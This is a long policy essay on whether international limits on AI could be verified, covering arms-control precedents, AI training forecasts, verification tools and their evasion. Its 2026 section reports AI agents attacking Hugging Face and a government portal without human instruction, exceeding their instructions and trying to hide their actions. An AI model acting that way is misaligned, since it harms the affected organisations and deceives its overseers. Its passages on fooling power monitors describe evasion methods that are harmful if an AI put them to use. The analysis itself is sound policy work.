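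| India's first nuclear test, May 1974 | Published export rules of the Nuclear Suppliers Group | Nearly four years | Countries buying nuclear goods |
| Discovery of Iraq's weapons programme, 1991 | The IAEA's Additional Protocol | Six years | States that chose to join |
| Exposure of Iran's secret programme, 2002 | A deal limiting Iran's nuclear work | 13 years | Iran |

During the Cuban missile crisis, messages between the leaders took so long to arrive that Nikita Khrushchev announced over Moscow radio that he was withdrawing his missiles. The hotline dealt with that delay but did not limit either country's weapons.

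Finke notes that President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of the Cuban Missile Crisis leading to nuclear war at one in three or higher. Finke argues that strong fear of nuclear war explains why members of the NPT accepted IAEA inspections that might otherwise have seemed too costly or intrusive. This explanation fits countries without nuclear weapons better than it fits the United States and the Soviet Union, which had nearly fought. In 1963 the two tried to ban all nuclear tests, but the United States wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory and the Soviet Union would allow no more than three. They settled for banning tests in the air, in space and under water, which each could monitor from outside the other's territory.

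The Cuban Missile Crisis helped produce one verified ban. In 1967 Latin American governments agreed to keep their region free of nuclear weapons and to accept IAEA safeguards. They had seen how close a war could come, and they had no nuclear arsenals to give up or nuclear military secrets to protect.

India made the nuclear device it tested in 1974 with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The following year, seven supplier countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, began meeting in London. They agreed to sell certain nuclear goods only where IAEA safeguards would apply. The suppliers lost some business but kept their own weapons, and India, which accepted no new limit, tested again in 1998. This is the most encouraging of the historical cases for an agreement against terrorists or new AI powers, because the United States and the Soviet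 Union worked together to stop a technology from spreading even though they were rivals.

Iraq's hidden nuclear programme exposed a weakness in existing IAEA inspections, which the Additional Protocol was designed to address. States that join the protocol also tell the IAEA about some research that uses no nuclear material, and they let inspectors take samples at more places to look for traces of undeclared work. About 140 states have brought it into force. The IAEA took six years to develop the protocol, even though it already had trained staff and legal agreements. Governments starting from nothing with AI might well take longer.

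Iran's case took even longer. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024) recounts that an Iranian opposition group revealed the secret nuclear programme in 2002. IAEA inspectors then found that Iran had violated the NPT, and the Security Council imposed sanctions. In a 2015 deal, Iran accepted extensive monitoring in exchange for the lifting of sanctions. The United States withdrew in 2018, under a president who had not negotiated the deal, although the IAEA was reporting at the time that Iran was complying.

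These cases suggest that frightened governments can set up a hotline quickly and agree fairly soon on restrictions for others, but the superpowers took decades to accept inspections of their own missiles under the INF Treaty. Once they did, they inspected often. Scher and colleagues note that verifying START I, a 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, involved hundreds of on-site inspections in its first few years.

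### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. According to Wasil and colleagues, its members share information voluntarily and consult each other about suspected violations instead of relying on inspections.

The Soviet Union violated the ban on biological weapons with a large, secret programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Other governments were suspicious but could not prove what had happened, and the programme stayed hidden until defectors exposed it a decade later. By then there had been a fatal accident and a proven violation by a major power, two of the events that people expect to create demand for verification.

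From 1995, negotiators worked on a protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention that would have allowed inspections. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, partly because inspectors might learn its drug companies' commercial secrets and partly because it doubted that they would catch violators. That autumn, letters containing anthrax, sent to American journalists and senators, killed five people. The US government kept its position, and in December it proposed ending the negotiations.

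The 2001 anthrax letters probably made inspections look less useful. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, whom foreign inspectors would have been very unlikely to stop. A government that fears a lone attacker will spend money on policing and vaccines before it opens its laboratories to other states. An attack by a small group using AI could have the same effect.

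Interest in verifying the Biological Weapons Convention has grown again. Trump told the UN in September 2025 that his administration would pioneer an AI system to verify it, but the convention still has no verification system. NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, says in *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) that the convention faces "a defining test" as science accelerates. Khotcholava (2026) argues in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* that measures to strengthen it must cover AI-enabled threats as well as threats to agriculture and materiel. So a scare about AI and disease might lead to inspections of biology laboratories before inspections of data centres.

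A ban without inspectors did not stop the Soviet programme, which supports Wasil and colleagues' conclusion that an AI agreement will probably need effective verification. But the events of 2001 suggest that governments may recognise this kind of failure and still refuse to fix it.

### How much a few cases can prove

People remember the Cuban crisis partly because arms control agreements followed it. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that a satellite warning of American missiles was false, and the incident did not lead to a treaty. Anyone who looks only at famous crises that led to agreements will overestimate how often a scare leads to controls.

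The cases are not independent either. The suppliers' group relied on the IAEA, and the IAEA learned from Iraq before it investigated Iran. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, finds that researchers on military AI draw on the same short list of treaties, including the INF Treaty, START and the chemical and biological conventions. The papers that cite these precedents therefore don't each add separate evidence.

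The anthrax letters show that an attack does not always make a government want inspections. Rivals can also accept inspections without a crisis, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which let them inspect each other's bases on a continent where neither had weapons to give up. Such examples can disprove a general rule, but there are too few to calculate how likely an AI disaster is to produce a verified treaty. The finding that governments set up hotlines quickly and inspections slowly is more reliable because it recurs in several cases, though nearly all of them involve nuclear technology, which governments owned and controlled far more tightly than AI.

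### What happened in 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face in July was the first widely known case of AI agents attacking another company's systems without instructions from a person. The agents also tried to hide what they had done. VOA reports that Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

More disclosures came in September, when OpenAI said that agents searching federal websites over the summer had gone beyond their instructions (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). In one case, they reposted public information from the financial regulator elsewhere online. The agencies involved found no sign that the agents had obtained private data. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after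 security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026).

OpenAI paused training of its latest models on 25 September, for the second time in three months. The Straits Times attributes this pause to a research model that gained limited internet access through an error. OpenAI tightened its security and resumed training on 1 October. It expects to have to pause again as AI develops.

Governments responded too. Trump persuaded several technology companies to sign the White House accord, which The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* describes as mainly self-regulation. The United States and China agreed on their incident channel. At a summit in Barbados in November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to create a framework by 2027 for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reports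 that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had also signed a "Paris Call for AI Security". French President Emmanuel Macron wants market access to depend on agreement with its principles.

None of this is a verified limit between states. The main reason is probably that the US government did not conclude that racing was too dangerous. Trump believes fears about AI are overblown, so he likely sees little to gain from a limit on both countries. After the September summit, he said the US was not going to be "putting on brakes".

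The harm was also small enough for the companies to handle. OpenAI found problems, stopped for less than a week and announced repairs. Each repair made the incident look like an engineering fault that a competent company could fix by itself. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had found several other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they said they had not verified the fixes.

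China had little basis for demanding proof that OpenAI had stopped training, because the known victims were mostly American organisations or, in the Australian case, the government of an American ally. Beijing could have asked for that proof if the agents had entered a Chinese hospital's computers. Instead, Chinese officials had to take the company's word for the pause, and they had no agreement under which to ask for more.

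The two governments also had no limit ready to sign, and even the incident channel was unfinished. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported in mid-November that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

The incidents probably made the channel more urgent and gave officials a concrete example to discuss, but the break-in seems less clearly the cause of the channel than the Cuban crisis was of the hotline. Trump and Xi agreed to the channel less than three months after the break-in, but they had already agreed in May to hold a dialogue on AI. Chinese concern had also been growing before July. The Korea Times cites a finding by Concordia AI that researchers in China were publishing about 60% more papers a month on frontier AI safety in April 2026 than in June 2025.

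Christiano regards the July break-in as far more serious than the damage suggests. He says it unfolded almost as an attempted AI takeover would, except that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles or aim for full control. On this view, people were lucky, and the next incident could be much worse. Someone who shares Trump's opinion can see the same incident as a test that went wrong and a problem the company fixed. More incidents of this size may not settle the disagreement, because each side can already explain them.

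Five months is also a short time to judge by. The Nuclear Suppliers Group took years to publish its rules, and officials who dismissed a treaty in 2026 may change their minds after another accident. McGuire told a panel that the September summit's limited results might already be close to the most the two countries' relationship could allow.

### What forecasters expect

Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive vary widely with the definition. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers mentioned earlier, the combined forecast gave an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. For machines that could fully automate every occupation, the even-chance date was 2116. The two descriptions sound almost the same, but the dates are 69 years apart. The survey is also three years old, and AI has improved a great deal since.

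The date when AI can do AI research matters more for verification than the date when it can do everything. In August 2025, 627 Metaculus forecasters expected AIs to write programs that can program AIs by about April 2028. Christiano's estimate of a year or two from November 2026 puts much faster progress at a similar date, although his estimate concerns the speed of research and the Metaculus question concerns a single ability.

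Metaculus users also estimated that it would take 32 months to get from "weak" artificial general intelligence to superintelligence, less than half the time the IAEA needed to agree on its new protocol after Iraq. The website defines "weak" artificial general intelligence by a short list of tests, such as doing well in a school mathematics exam and learning an old video game.

An international agreement looks much less likely on that timescale. In June 2026, 144 Metaculus forecasters gave a 9% chance that the United States and China would agree to limit frontier AI development before 2029. A broader Metaculus question, *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024), also counts treaties that only monitor development. In July 2025 the estimate was 19% by 2030, 30% by 2035 and 40% by 2040. A month later it was down to 16% by 2030 and 25% by 2035, but only 22 people had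 taken part, so a few votes could have moved it.

All these forecasts of an agreement date from before the Hugging Face break-in, but specialists who spoke afterwards were no more optimistic about a treaty. In *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, Campbell (2026) thought a sweeping agreement to slow AI unlikely but saw an opening for cooperation on the most dangerous risks. In November, Chan called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" (The Straits Times, *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*). In June, Metaculus users had also put the chance of the US government taking control of an American AI company or project before 2029 at 23%, more than twice the chance they gave to an agreement with China.

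## Whether compliance could be checked in time

OpenAI stopped training its latest models for six days in September 2026, and no foreign government had the right to verify the pause. A right to visit would not have helped much on its own. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which led the study by Harack and colleagues, points out that someone standing beside a computer can learn almost nothing about its calculations without special tools. Many of those tools exist only as designs or laboratory prototypes.

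If a crisis persuaded governments to limit AI next month, they could therefore check compliance with some limits at once, but with others only after years of work. They may not have that long, since Christiano expects AI to start improving much faster within a year or two.

### Ratings for today and for five years' time

Harack and colleagues rated examples from each of their five families of agreements twice, once assuming that governments adopted them today and once assuming that governments first spent five years seriously preparing.

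| Agreement | Verifiable today? | Verifiable after five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Sharing AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Pooling resources for an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detecting and responding to dangerous computations | No | Maybe |
| Regulating computations in data centres | No | Yes |
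| Regulating AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The political limits arise because a state that sends chips or knowledge has to live with some risk that the recipient will misuse them.

The agreements that states could verify today would do little to slow an AI race. A limit on training needs rules about data-centre computations, whether Washington and Beijing agree on it alone or as part of a wider halt. Whether states could verify those rules is rated "no" today and "yes" after preparation, so the case for preparing early depends heavily on the rating of this one type of rule.

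The ratings are expert judgments rather than test results, but Harack and colleagues made them under four pessimistic assumptions. They assume that a developer could train a large model across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, so inspectors could not just watch a few giant sites. They also assume that better algorithms might quickly increase what a given number of chips can do, that armies and intelligence agencies would use AI for secret work, and that a treaty might have to cover even that work. A scheme that works under these assumptions should also work under easier conditions. The assumptions do not cover political will, however, and Harack and colleagues say that without it AI computations will stay largely unverifiable.

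Compliance is relatively easy to check at data centres because they stay in one place. Inspectors can examine the hardware once and then monitor the building to make sure nobody alters it. They can also put recording devices on the network cables instead of inside the AI chips. These devices don't need the most advanced manufacturing, so two rivals could make them together in an older factory while watching each other. Harack and colleagues think this might take as little as several months of focused work. New features inside the chips would take years, and nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it.

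Compliance is hard to check for weapons because they move and armies keep them secret. A drone's owner could load new targeting software the day after an inspection. A device that reported on the drone continuously might give away its position, and an enemy who learned how it chose targets could learn to avoid it. The understanding Bessent described after the Shenzhen summit, about keeping humans involved in military decisions, is therefore the kind of agreement that is hardest to verify.

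### Checking one claim

Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. A state declares a data centre with 20,000 H100s and claims that no run there exceeded the limit in the past year. It says it used the chips that year for inference, which means running finished models to answer customers' questions.

Other governments could begin checking without visiting the site. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes satellites that can identify specialised cooling units and detect heat from computers in infrared. Electricity data would give a rough idea of how much computing the site does. If each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, the site would draw about 28 megawatts. At 40% of their peak speed, its chips could perform about 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year. An outside observer could therefore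 learn that the site was capable of a forbidden run, but not whether one took place. The same calculation would show that a site a tenth of the size was not capable of one, unless it was working with other sites.

Inspectors could then check that the site has 20,000 chips. They would compare serial numbers with the manufacturer's sales records, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none left or arrived unnoticed. MIRI says inspections of this kind could start almost immediately.

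The count would let inspectors do what *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls compute accounting, which means matching chip-hours to permitted work. The site has about 175 million chip-hours a year, and a forbidden run of 10²⁶ FLOP would use about 70 million of them at 40% of peak speed. If inspectors could account for more than 105 million, too few would remain for the forbidden run. But the state could train with shorter, less precise numbers, which H100s can process about twice as fast. The run would then need only 35 million chip-hours, and inspectors would have to account for more than 140 million, or 80% of the total.

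To do that, they need to know what the chips were doing. A power meter could help distinguish training from inference. In large-scale training, thousands of chips calculate together and then slow down while they exchange results, so the site's power use rises and falls about once a second. Power use during inference is more irregular, because customers' requests arrive and finish at different times.

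Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a meter on a whole facility's supply could detect that rhythm. Their method needs only two readings a second and can follow the rhythm even when it drifts. It detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1% of cases. They then tried eight ways of disguising the runs. Only wildly varying the amount of calculation in each step worked, hiding up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day the method still detected at least 87% of these runs.

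In small-scale training, a developer who used the disguise also needed 93% to 267% more computing power to get an equally good model. If that carried over to the forbidden run, it would need 135 million to 257 million chip-hours instead of 70 million. The upper figure is more than the site can supply in a year. However, these results come from simulated power data, and a real data centre may be messier. Other work with a similar rhythm can also set off the alarm.

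A mutually trusted data centre could check the details of a state's declaration. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device on the cables between a monitored data centre and the outside world that would hash all data passing through. The state would keep the original data. Later, the Verifier would pick some of the hashes at random, and the state would send the data behind them to the trusted data centre. Computers there would check that the data matched the hashes, repeat the calculations and report whether the results agreed with the declaration. The Verifier would never see the data. If the state had misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random picks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record.

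AI chips do not always produce exactly the same output twice, which makes repeating a calculation a less conclusive check. Inspectors have to allow small differences, and a cheat could hide information in them. The proposed device is meant to stop the results of a secret training run from leaving the building over the cables. It would not stop the run itself, and guards would still have to search for anyone carrying out a copy of the model on a drive.

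Even if every check succeeded, the state might have trained a forbidden model at an undeclared data centre, which its claim did not cover. It might have spread one run over several small sites, none of which looked suspicious. Or it might have kept every run just below 10²⁶ FLOP and used better algorithms to build a model as dangerous as the ones the treaty was meant to prevent. In that last case, more inspectors would not help, because the state would have told the truth and complied with the treaty.

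### The six layers and the tests of 2026

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification for projects that use thousands of AI chips for months. They designed each layer to give evidence of compliance on its own, so that a failure in one would not ruin the whole system.

| Layer | What it could reveal | Readiness in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Which models and code the chips ran | Basic versions on sale; versions that rival states could trust only proposed |
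| Network taps | Whether data sent between chips fits the declared work | Designs, and a pilot in progress |
| Power meters and other sensors | How hard the chips worked, and on what kind of task | Prototypes tested on single chips; whole facilities only simulated |
| Whistleblower programmes | Whatever an employee knows and will report | Exist in other fields and need no new technology |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between employees' accounts | Exist in other fields and need no new technology |
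| National intelligence | Secret sites and plans | Exists, with unknown effectiveness |

The basic security features include confidential computing, which Nvidia's H100 and newer Blackwell chips already offer. It keeps data hidden while a chip processes it and lets the chip certify which code it ran. Users have to trust the chip's maker, as *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) notes, and China is unlikely to trust Nvidia that far. The UN brief adds that confidential computing probably couldn't withstand every attack a state could mount.

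Most of the newest evidence concerns sensors. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) used power measurements from a single Nvidia H200 to tell training apart from inference and other work. Its detector was 97% accurate on models it had not seen. When the operator disguised training as inference, an improved detector still caught it at least 99% of the time for three of the four disguises.

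A detector of that kind has to learn from examples of forbidden work. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead tried recording what permitted work looks like and flagging everything else. On one H200, the monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden within declared inference, usually within about three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

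That is impressive for one chip running a very small model. At the same rate, monitors on all 20,000 chips in the example above would raise about 2,300 false alarms an hour, though this estimate is unreliable because it is based on a single false alarm. Inspectors could probably ignore most of the false alarms, because a large training run would set off thousands of monitors at once.

Kimpson also found a serious weakness in the monitor, which depends on recordings of permitted work that inspectors have to make on the operator's own chips. If inspectors forget to record one kind of permitted work, the monitor raises constant alarms and they notice the mistake. But an operator who secretly trains a model during the recording can cause the monitor to classify training as permitted work. In one test, adding about 90 seconds of training to 28 minutes of reference data completely hid one form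 of secret training. The monitor still caught undisguised training, so a simple test would not have exposed the problem.

Two companies have started larger trials. Amodo, an engineering firm, says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it is building a pilot that combines network taps with repeated calculations on a rack of H200s. Lucid Computing, a startup, runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring equipment. That team controls the test plan and publishes its failures as well as its successes, which makes the trial more credible than a company's own demonstration. The paper gives no results from either project.

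Until there is much more progress, Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the layers that rely on chips, taps and sensors. The other three could provide some assurance sooner because they need relatively little preparation. They draw on the large workforce behind a frontier project, and money might encourage some of these workers to talk. For example, three whistleblowers received $83 million for exposing the misuse of customers' funds at Merrill Lynch, as Wasil and colleagues note. Wasil and colleagues also suggest regular in-person interviews, because an engineer in a closed military laboratory may have no safe way to contact an inspector.

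Several weak layers of verification can be strong in combination. If three layers each had a 50% chance of detecting a violation, and their failures were independent, there would be an 87.5% chance that at least one detected it. In practice the failures would often be related. For example, a small team of loyal engineers could keep a secret from both whistleblower programmes and interviewers.

### Inspectors in place of unfinished technology

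*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a November 2024 report from MIRI, acknowledges that most of the methods it describes need years of research. It is still hopeful because states can often do without those methods if they allow more physical access. For example, until chips can securely report their own location, inspectors can count them and install cameras.

Inspectors could also limit what a data centre can do. They might let a group of 128 chips exchange data quickly but allow only a slow connection to anything outside the group. That connection would still easily carry written answers to customers, but a large training run would become very inefficient because its chips have to exchange enormous amounts of data. The inspectors would need to see the cables, but not the company's code. According to the report, this would require only small changes to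 existing equipment.

Giving inspectors access exposes secrets, so the tradeoff between transparency and security is worst when governments are in a hurry. Inspectors who visit a building see how it is guarded, where its power comes in and which hardware it uses. Examining the code could reveal methods worth billions of dollars, and a rival's engineer would remember them after the inspection.

Commercial data centres might accept this in an emergency, but military ones probably would not, and a treaty that exempted them would leave an obvious place to cheat. Harack and colleagues suggest a cheap precaution: building AI data centres away from advanced weapons and other sensitive equipment. Governments can do that now, before anyone has agreed to an inspection.

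### A sudden crisis or five years of preparation

The choice of limits would depend on how much warning governments had. These are rough judgments based on the state of the tools.

| Limit | In a sudden crisis | After five years of preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Shutting down declared data centres | Yes | Yes |
| Banning large training runs while inference continues | Weakly, unless states open their sites widely | Probably |
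| Testing models before release | A state might submit a different model for the test | Inspectors could probably confirm the right model, but tests might still miss dangers |
| Banning secret data centres | Only large ones, with luck | Better, if officials track chips from the factory |
| Controlling AI-enabled weapons | Hardly at all | To a limited extent |

A complete shutdown is easy to check because a data centre that is switched off uses little power and gives off little heat, so inspectors don't have to work out what its chips are calculating. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, argues that a treaty to pause training today would probably require a shutdown, confirmed by inspectors and satellites, and that better verification tools would let the data centres turn back on. He says he is not an expert, but his argument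 fits the evidence. The same chips serve hospitals, banks and software companies, so the harm from a shutdown would grow every week. Governments might lift it before the tools to replace it were ready.

Some of the preparation can't be rushed. Officials can start recording new chips at the factory at any time, but they may never find all the chips already sold. The MIRI report lists chip tracking among the tasks that must start early, along with building trusted data centres and protecting trained models from theft.

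Five years may also be the wrong figure. Experts who spoke to the UN's advisers disagreed widely about building verification into AI hardware. The most optimistic thought it would take two years and tens of millions of dollars to reach production at scale, while the most pessimistic called it a "total impossibility". The MIRI report estimated in 2024 that engineers would need less than two years to design and test a secure monitoring processor that could be added to existing chips. Two years have passed, and the sensor tests described above still involve single chips or simulations. The estimate assumed a determined effort, so this doesn't refute it, but it suggests that Harack and colleagues' five years of serious effort have barely begun.

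### Whether tools create political will

Supporters of early investment say that governments rarely negotiate limits they cannot check. Harack and colleagues cite the INF Treaty, which became possible partly because of new ways to verify missiles. In the payoff model, better tools raise the chance of detection and reduce the secrets an inspected state gives away. Both effects could persuade a government that was already close to accepting an agreement.

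The early work would also be cheap. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a demonstration version of their device would take a small team of engineers a few months. If governments never wanted a treaty, they would have wasted little money. Without verification tools, governments in a crisis might have to choose between exposing their laboratories and shutting down their data centres.

Sceptics can reply that better tools do not make a government want an agreement. A president who expects to win the race will not stop because power meters have improved. Someone also has to install the equipment in thousands of working data centres, and their owners have no reason to allow that until a government insists. A government that didn't want limits could even use research to delay them, by always asking for one more test. Dong favours joint scientific work on verification but calls it naive to think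 it could take politics out of technology, since governments would still argue about where to draw the red lines.

The history of nuclear test bans supports parts of both arguments. Project Vela, which Amodo takes as a model for AI, was a US research programme on detecting nuclear explosions that began in 1959. The partial ban of 1963 still left out underground tests, partly because small explosions were hard to tell from earthquakes. Better seismology later helped negotiators write the complete ban of 1996, but that ban has still not taken effect because some governments have not ratified it.

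Governments may also build some of the tools for other reasons. The Chip Security Act, the location-tracking bill before Congress, is a response to smuggling. According to Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations*, it passed a House committee in 2026 with overwhelming support. Trackers would give a future inspectorate a useful record of where American chips had gone. But China would have had no part in designing the trackers and would probably not accept their data as neutral evidence.

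## Whose participation an arrangement would need

Inspectors can install power meters and network taps in a data center only if its owner lets them. Private companies own most data centers, and the factories that make their chips are mostly in East Asia. A deal between the US and Chinese presidents would therefore depend on many people who had not signed it. Their number will grow if dangerous AI becomes cheaper to build.

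### The actors and what they control

| Actor | Could reveal | Could refuse | Could enforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip designers | Who first bought each chip | Sales and software updates | Location checks or renewable permissions in new chips |
| Chip factories and their suppliers | How many chips exist | Production, machines and spare parts | A ceiling on new chips |
| Cloud companies | Who rented chips, how many and for how long | Service | Identity checks on customers |
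| Frontier developers | Training plans, test results and incidents | Access for outside evaluators | Pauses and security rules of their own |
| Open-weight developers | The whole model, to everyone | Publication | Almost nothing after release |
| States that host data centres | Chip imports, building permits and power use | Entry to foreign inspectors | Court orders, or disconnection from the grid |
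| Intelligence agencies | Secret sites and plans | To share what they know | Sabotage |

Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of the world's AI computing power, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, and Google and Amazon supply much of the rest. An estimate in Epoch AI's research collection *Geopolitics of AI* puts Huawei's 2026 production of computing power at less than 4% of Nvidia's.

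Nvidia might have a commercial reason to help inspectors. Baker and colleagues suggest that if someone could confirm how foreign buyers use their chips, the US government would have less need to ban sales to whole countries, and American companies could sell more. But if a chip needs renewed permission to keep working, whoever grants that permission has power over the chip's owner. Baker and colleagues therefore want several parties to approve any enforcement of this kind.

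One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. MIRI's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* counts fewer than 20 factories that inspectors would have to watch.

Inspectors may find it easier to count memory for AI chips than processors, because few of the parts they counted would be meant for phones. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used only about 11% of the world's most advanced processor wafers in 2024 and 2025, because phones and laptops need them too. In the second half of 2025, the same four companies used nearly all the high-bandwidth memory, a fast type of memory that AI chips need. Three companies make it: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States.

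Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or chips they rent abroad. Epoch AI's estimates of smuggling through 2025 range from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100 equivalents, with a median of 660,000, or about a third of China's total.

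OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all their chips, so an inspector could check either company's account of a training run against its cloud provider's records. Google is harder to check because it designs chips, owns data centres and trains models. Outside evidence would have to come from suppliers such as Broadcom, which shipped about 800,000 of Google's chips in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

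A treaty that covered only frontier developers would probably miss most of the world's AI hardware. OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. The stronger reason to include frontier developers is what their staff know. A cloud company can see that a customer ran 30,000 chips for three months, but only the developer can explain what the model trained on them learned to do.

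Open-weight developers' one important decision is whether to publish a model, because others can then improve it with little compute. MIRI's draft treaty would limit further training to 10²³ FLOP, which about 32 H100s could perform in three months.

About 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States, 10% in China and 18% elsewhere. If that 18% share applies to the world total of 17.1 million H100 equivalents in Stanford HAI's report, other countries have about three million. Their customs officers also have access to information that officials in Washington and Beijing lack. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI found the gap in published statistics and considers it consistent with smuggling, but only someone with access to the shipments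 could confirm what they contained.

Intelligence agencies could find what other participants had missed or hidden. However, Baker and colleagues note that other countries have trouble verifying these agencies' claims. Members without large spy services would have to take accusations on trust, which gives the United States and China an advantage over them.

### How the list grows as training gets cheaper

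The number of chips that a dangerous model requires largely determines who could build one. Here is an illustration, which is not a forecast. Suppose that training such a model today takes 10²⁶ FLOP. A developer has 90 days and uses chips that perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, about the speed of an H100, at 40% of their peak. With 86,400 seconds in a day, the number of chips is

$$N = \frac{10^{26}}{10^{15} \times 0.4 \times 90 \times 86{,}400} \approx 32{,}000.$$

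Few organisations have that many chips in one place. But if better algorithms make training *g* times more efficient each year, the same capability needs *N*/*g*³ chips after three years. That is about 1,200 chips if *g* = 3 and about 150 if *g* = 6. Those 150 chips would fit in 19 ordinary eight-chip servers and draw roughly 210 kilowatts, less than many hospitals use. Faster chips would lower the count further.

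The figure of six comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability score, *C*, and assumed that it depends on training compute, *F*, as follows:

$$C = k \log F + b$$

Here *k* measures how much extra compute helps, and *b* measures the quality of the algorithms. The estimate of *k*, 0.168, comes from three generations of Meta's Llama models, chosen because the models within each generation shared a training method and differed mainly in size. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given score fell by a factor of about six each year (exp(0.297/0.168)).

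That estimate is fragile because it uses only four models from each Llama generation. The first two generations imply fivefold and fourfold yearly gains, while the third implies a 20-fold gain. The full range runs from no gain to a 50-fold gain. Ho and colleagues are more suspicious of the third result but found no strong reason to drop it.

Other researchers disagree by even more:

| Estimate | Yearly gain | Chips needed after three years |
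|---|---|---|
| Gains that do not depend on the size of the run | 1.1 times | About 25,000 |
| Earlier study led by Ho (2024) | 2.7 times | About 1,600 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 times | About 150 |
| MIRI | 20 times | About 4 |

The first two rates come from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), which compares several estimates. The earlier study covered 231 language models and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two to six times a year, but that range also comes from a 2024 study, so it may not be independent support.

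The 20-fold rate is the author's expectation in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, with an 80% interval from two to 200. It describes how quickly followers can reproduce a capability someone has already achieved, which is the relevant measure for a treaty about the spread of AI. But such a fast rate may not last three years, and the claim that four chips would be enough deserves little weight.

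The lowest rate is a good reason to be cautious about the others. Gundlach and others, whose work Tadepalli summarises, retrained older models with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a nearly 7,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, but only a factor of about 2.6 of it was independent of scale. The rest came from improvements that help large runs more than small ones. A group with 150 chips might therefore get much less from new algorithms than a frontier laboratory.

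Whose participation an arrangement would need also depends on why training is getting cheaper. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of the drop in cost may come from better data. If followers get that data by copying answers from stronger models, frontier developers could slow them by restricting access to those models, but they could do much less to keep followers from using a newly published algorithm.

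Tadepalli estimates that AI becomes about 2.1 times more efficient each time cumulative research effort doubles. This figure mostly concerns the efficiency of running models, but if training behaves similarly, a treaty that stopped research from growing would also slow the fall in the number of chips needed for training. Automated research could speed up that fall. In 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, AI research kept accelerating without any more chips or human researchers. Tadepalli warns against treating this as the probability of such an acceleration, because the data are too poor to estimate one.

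### Who can say no in Washington

The US Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty. If all 100 vote, 34 can stop it. The Senate approved the INF Treaty by 93 to 5 in 1988 and New START by 71 to 26 in 2010. In 1999 it rejected the treaty banning all nuclear tests, which needed 67 votes and got 48, with 51 against.

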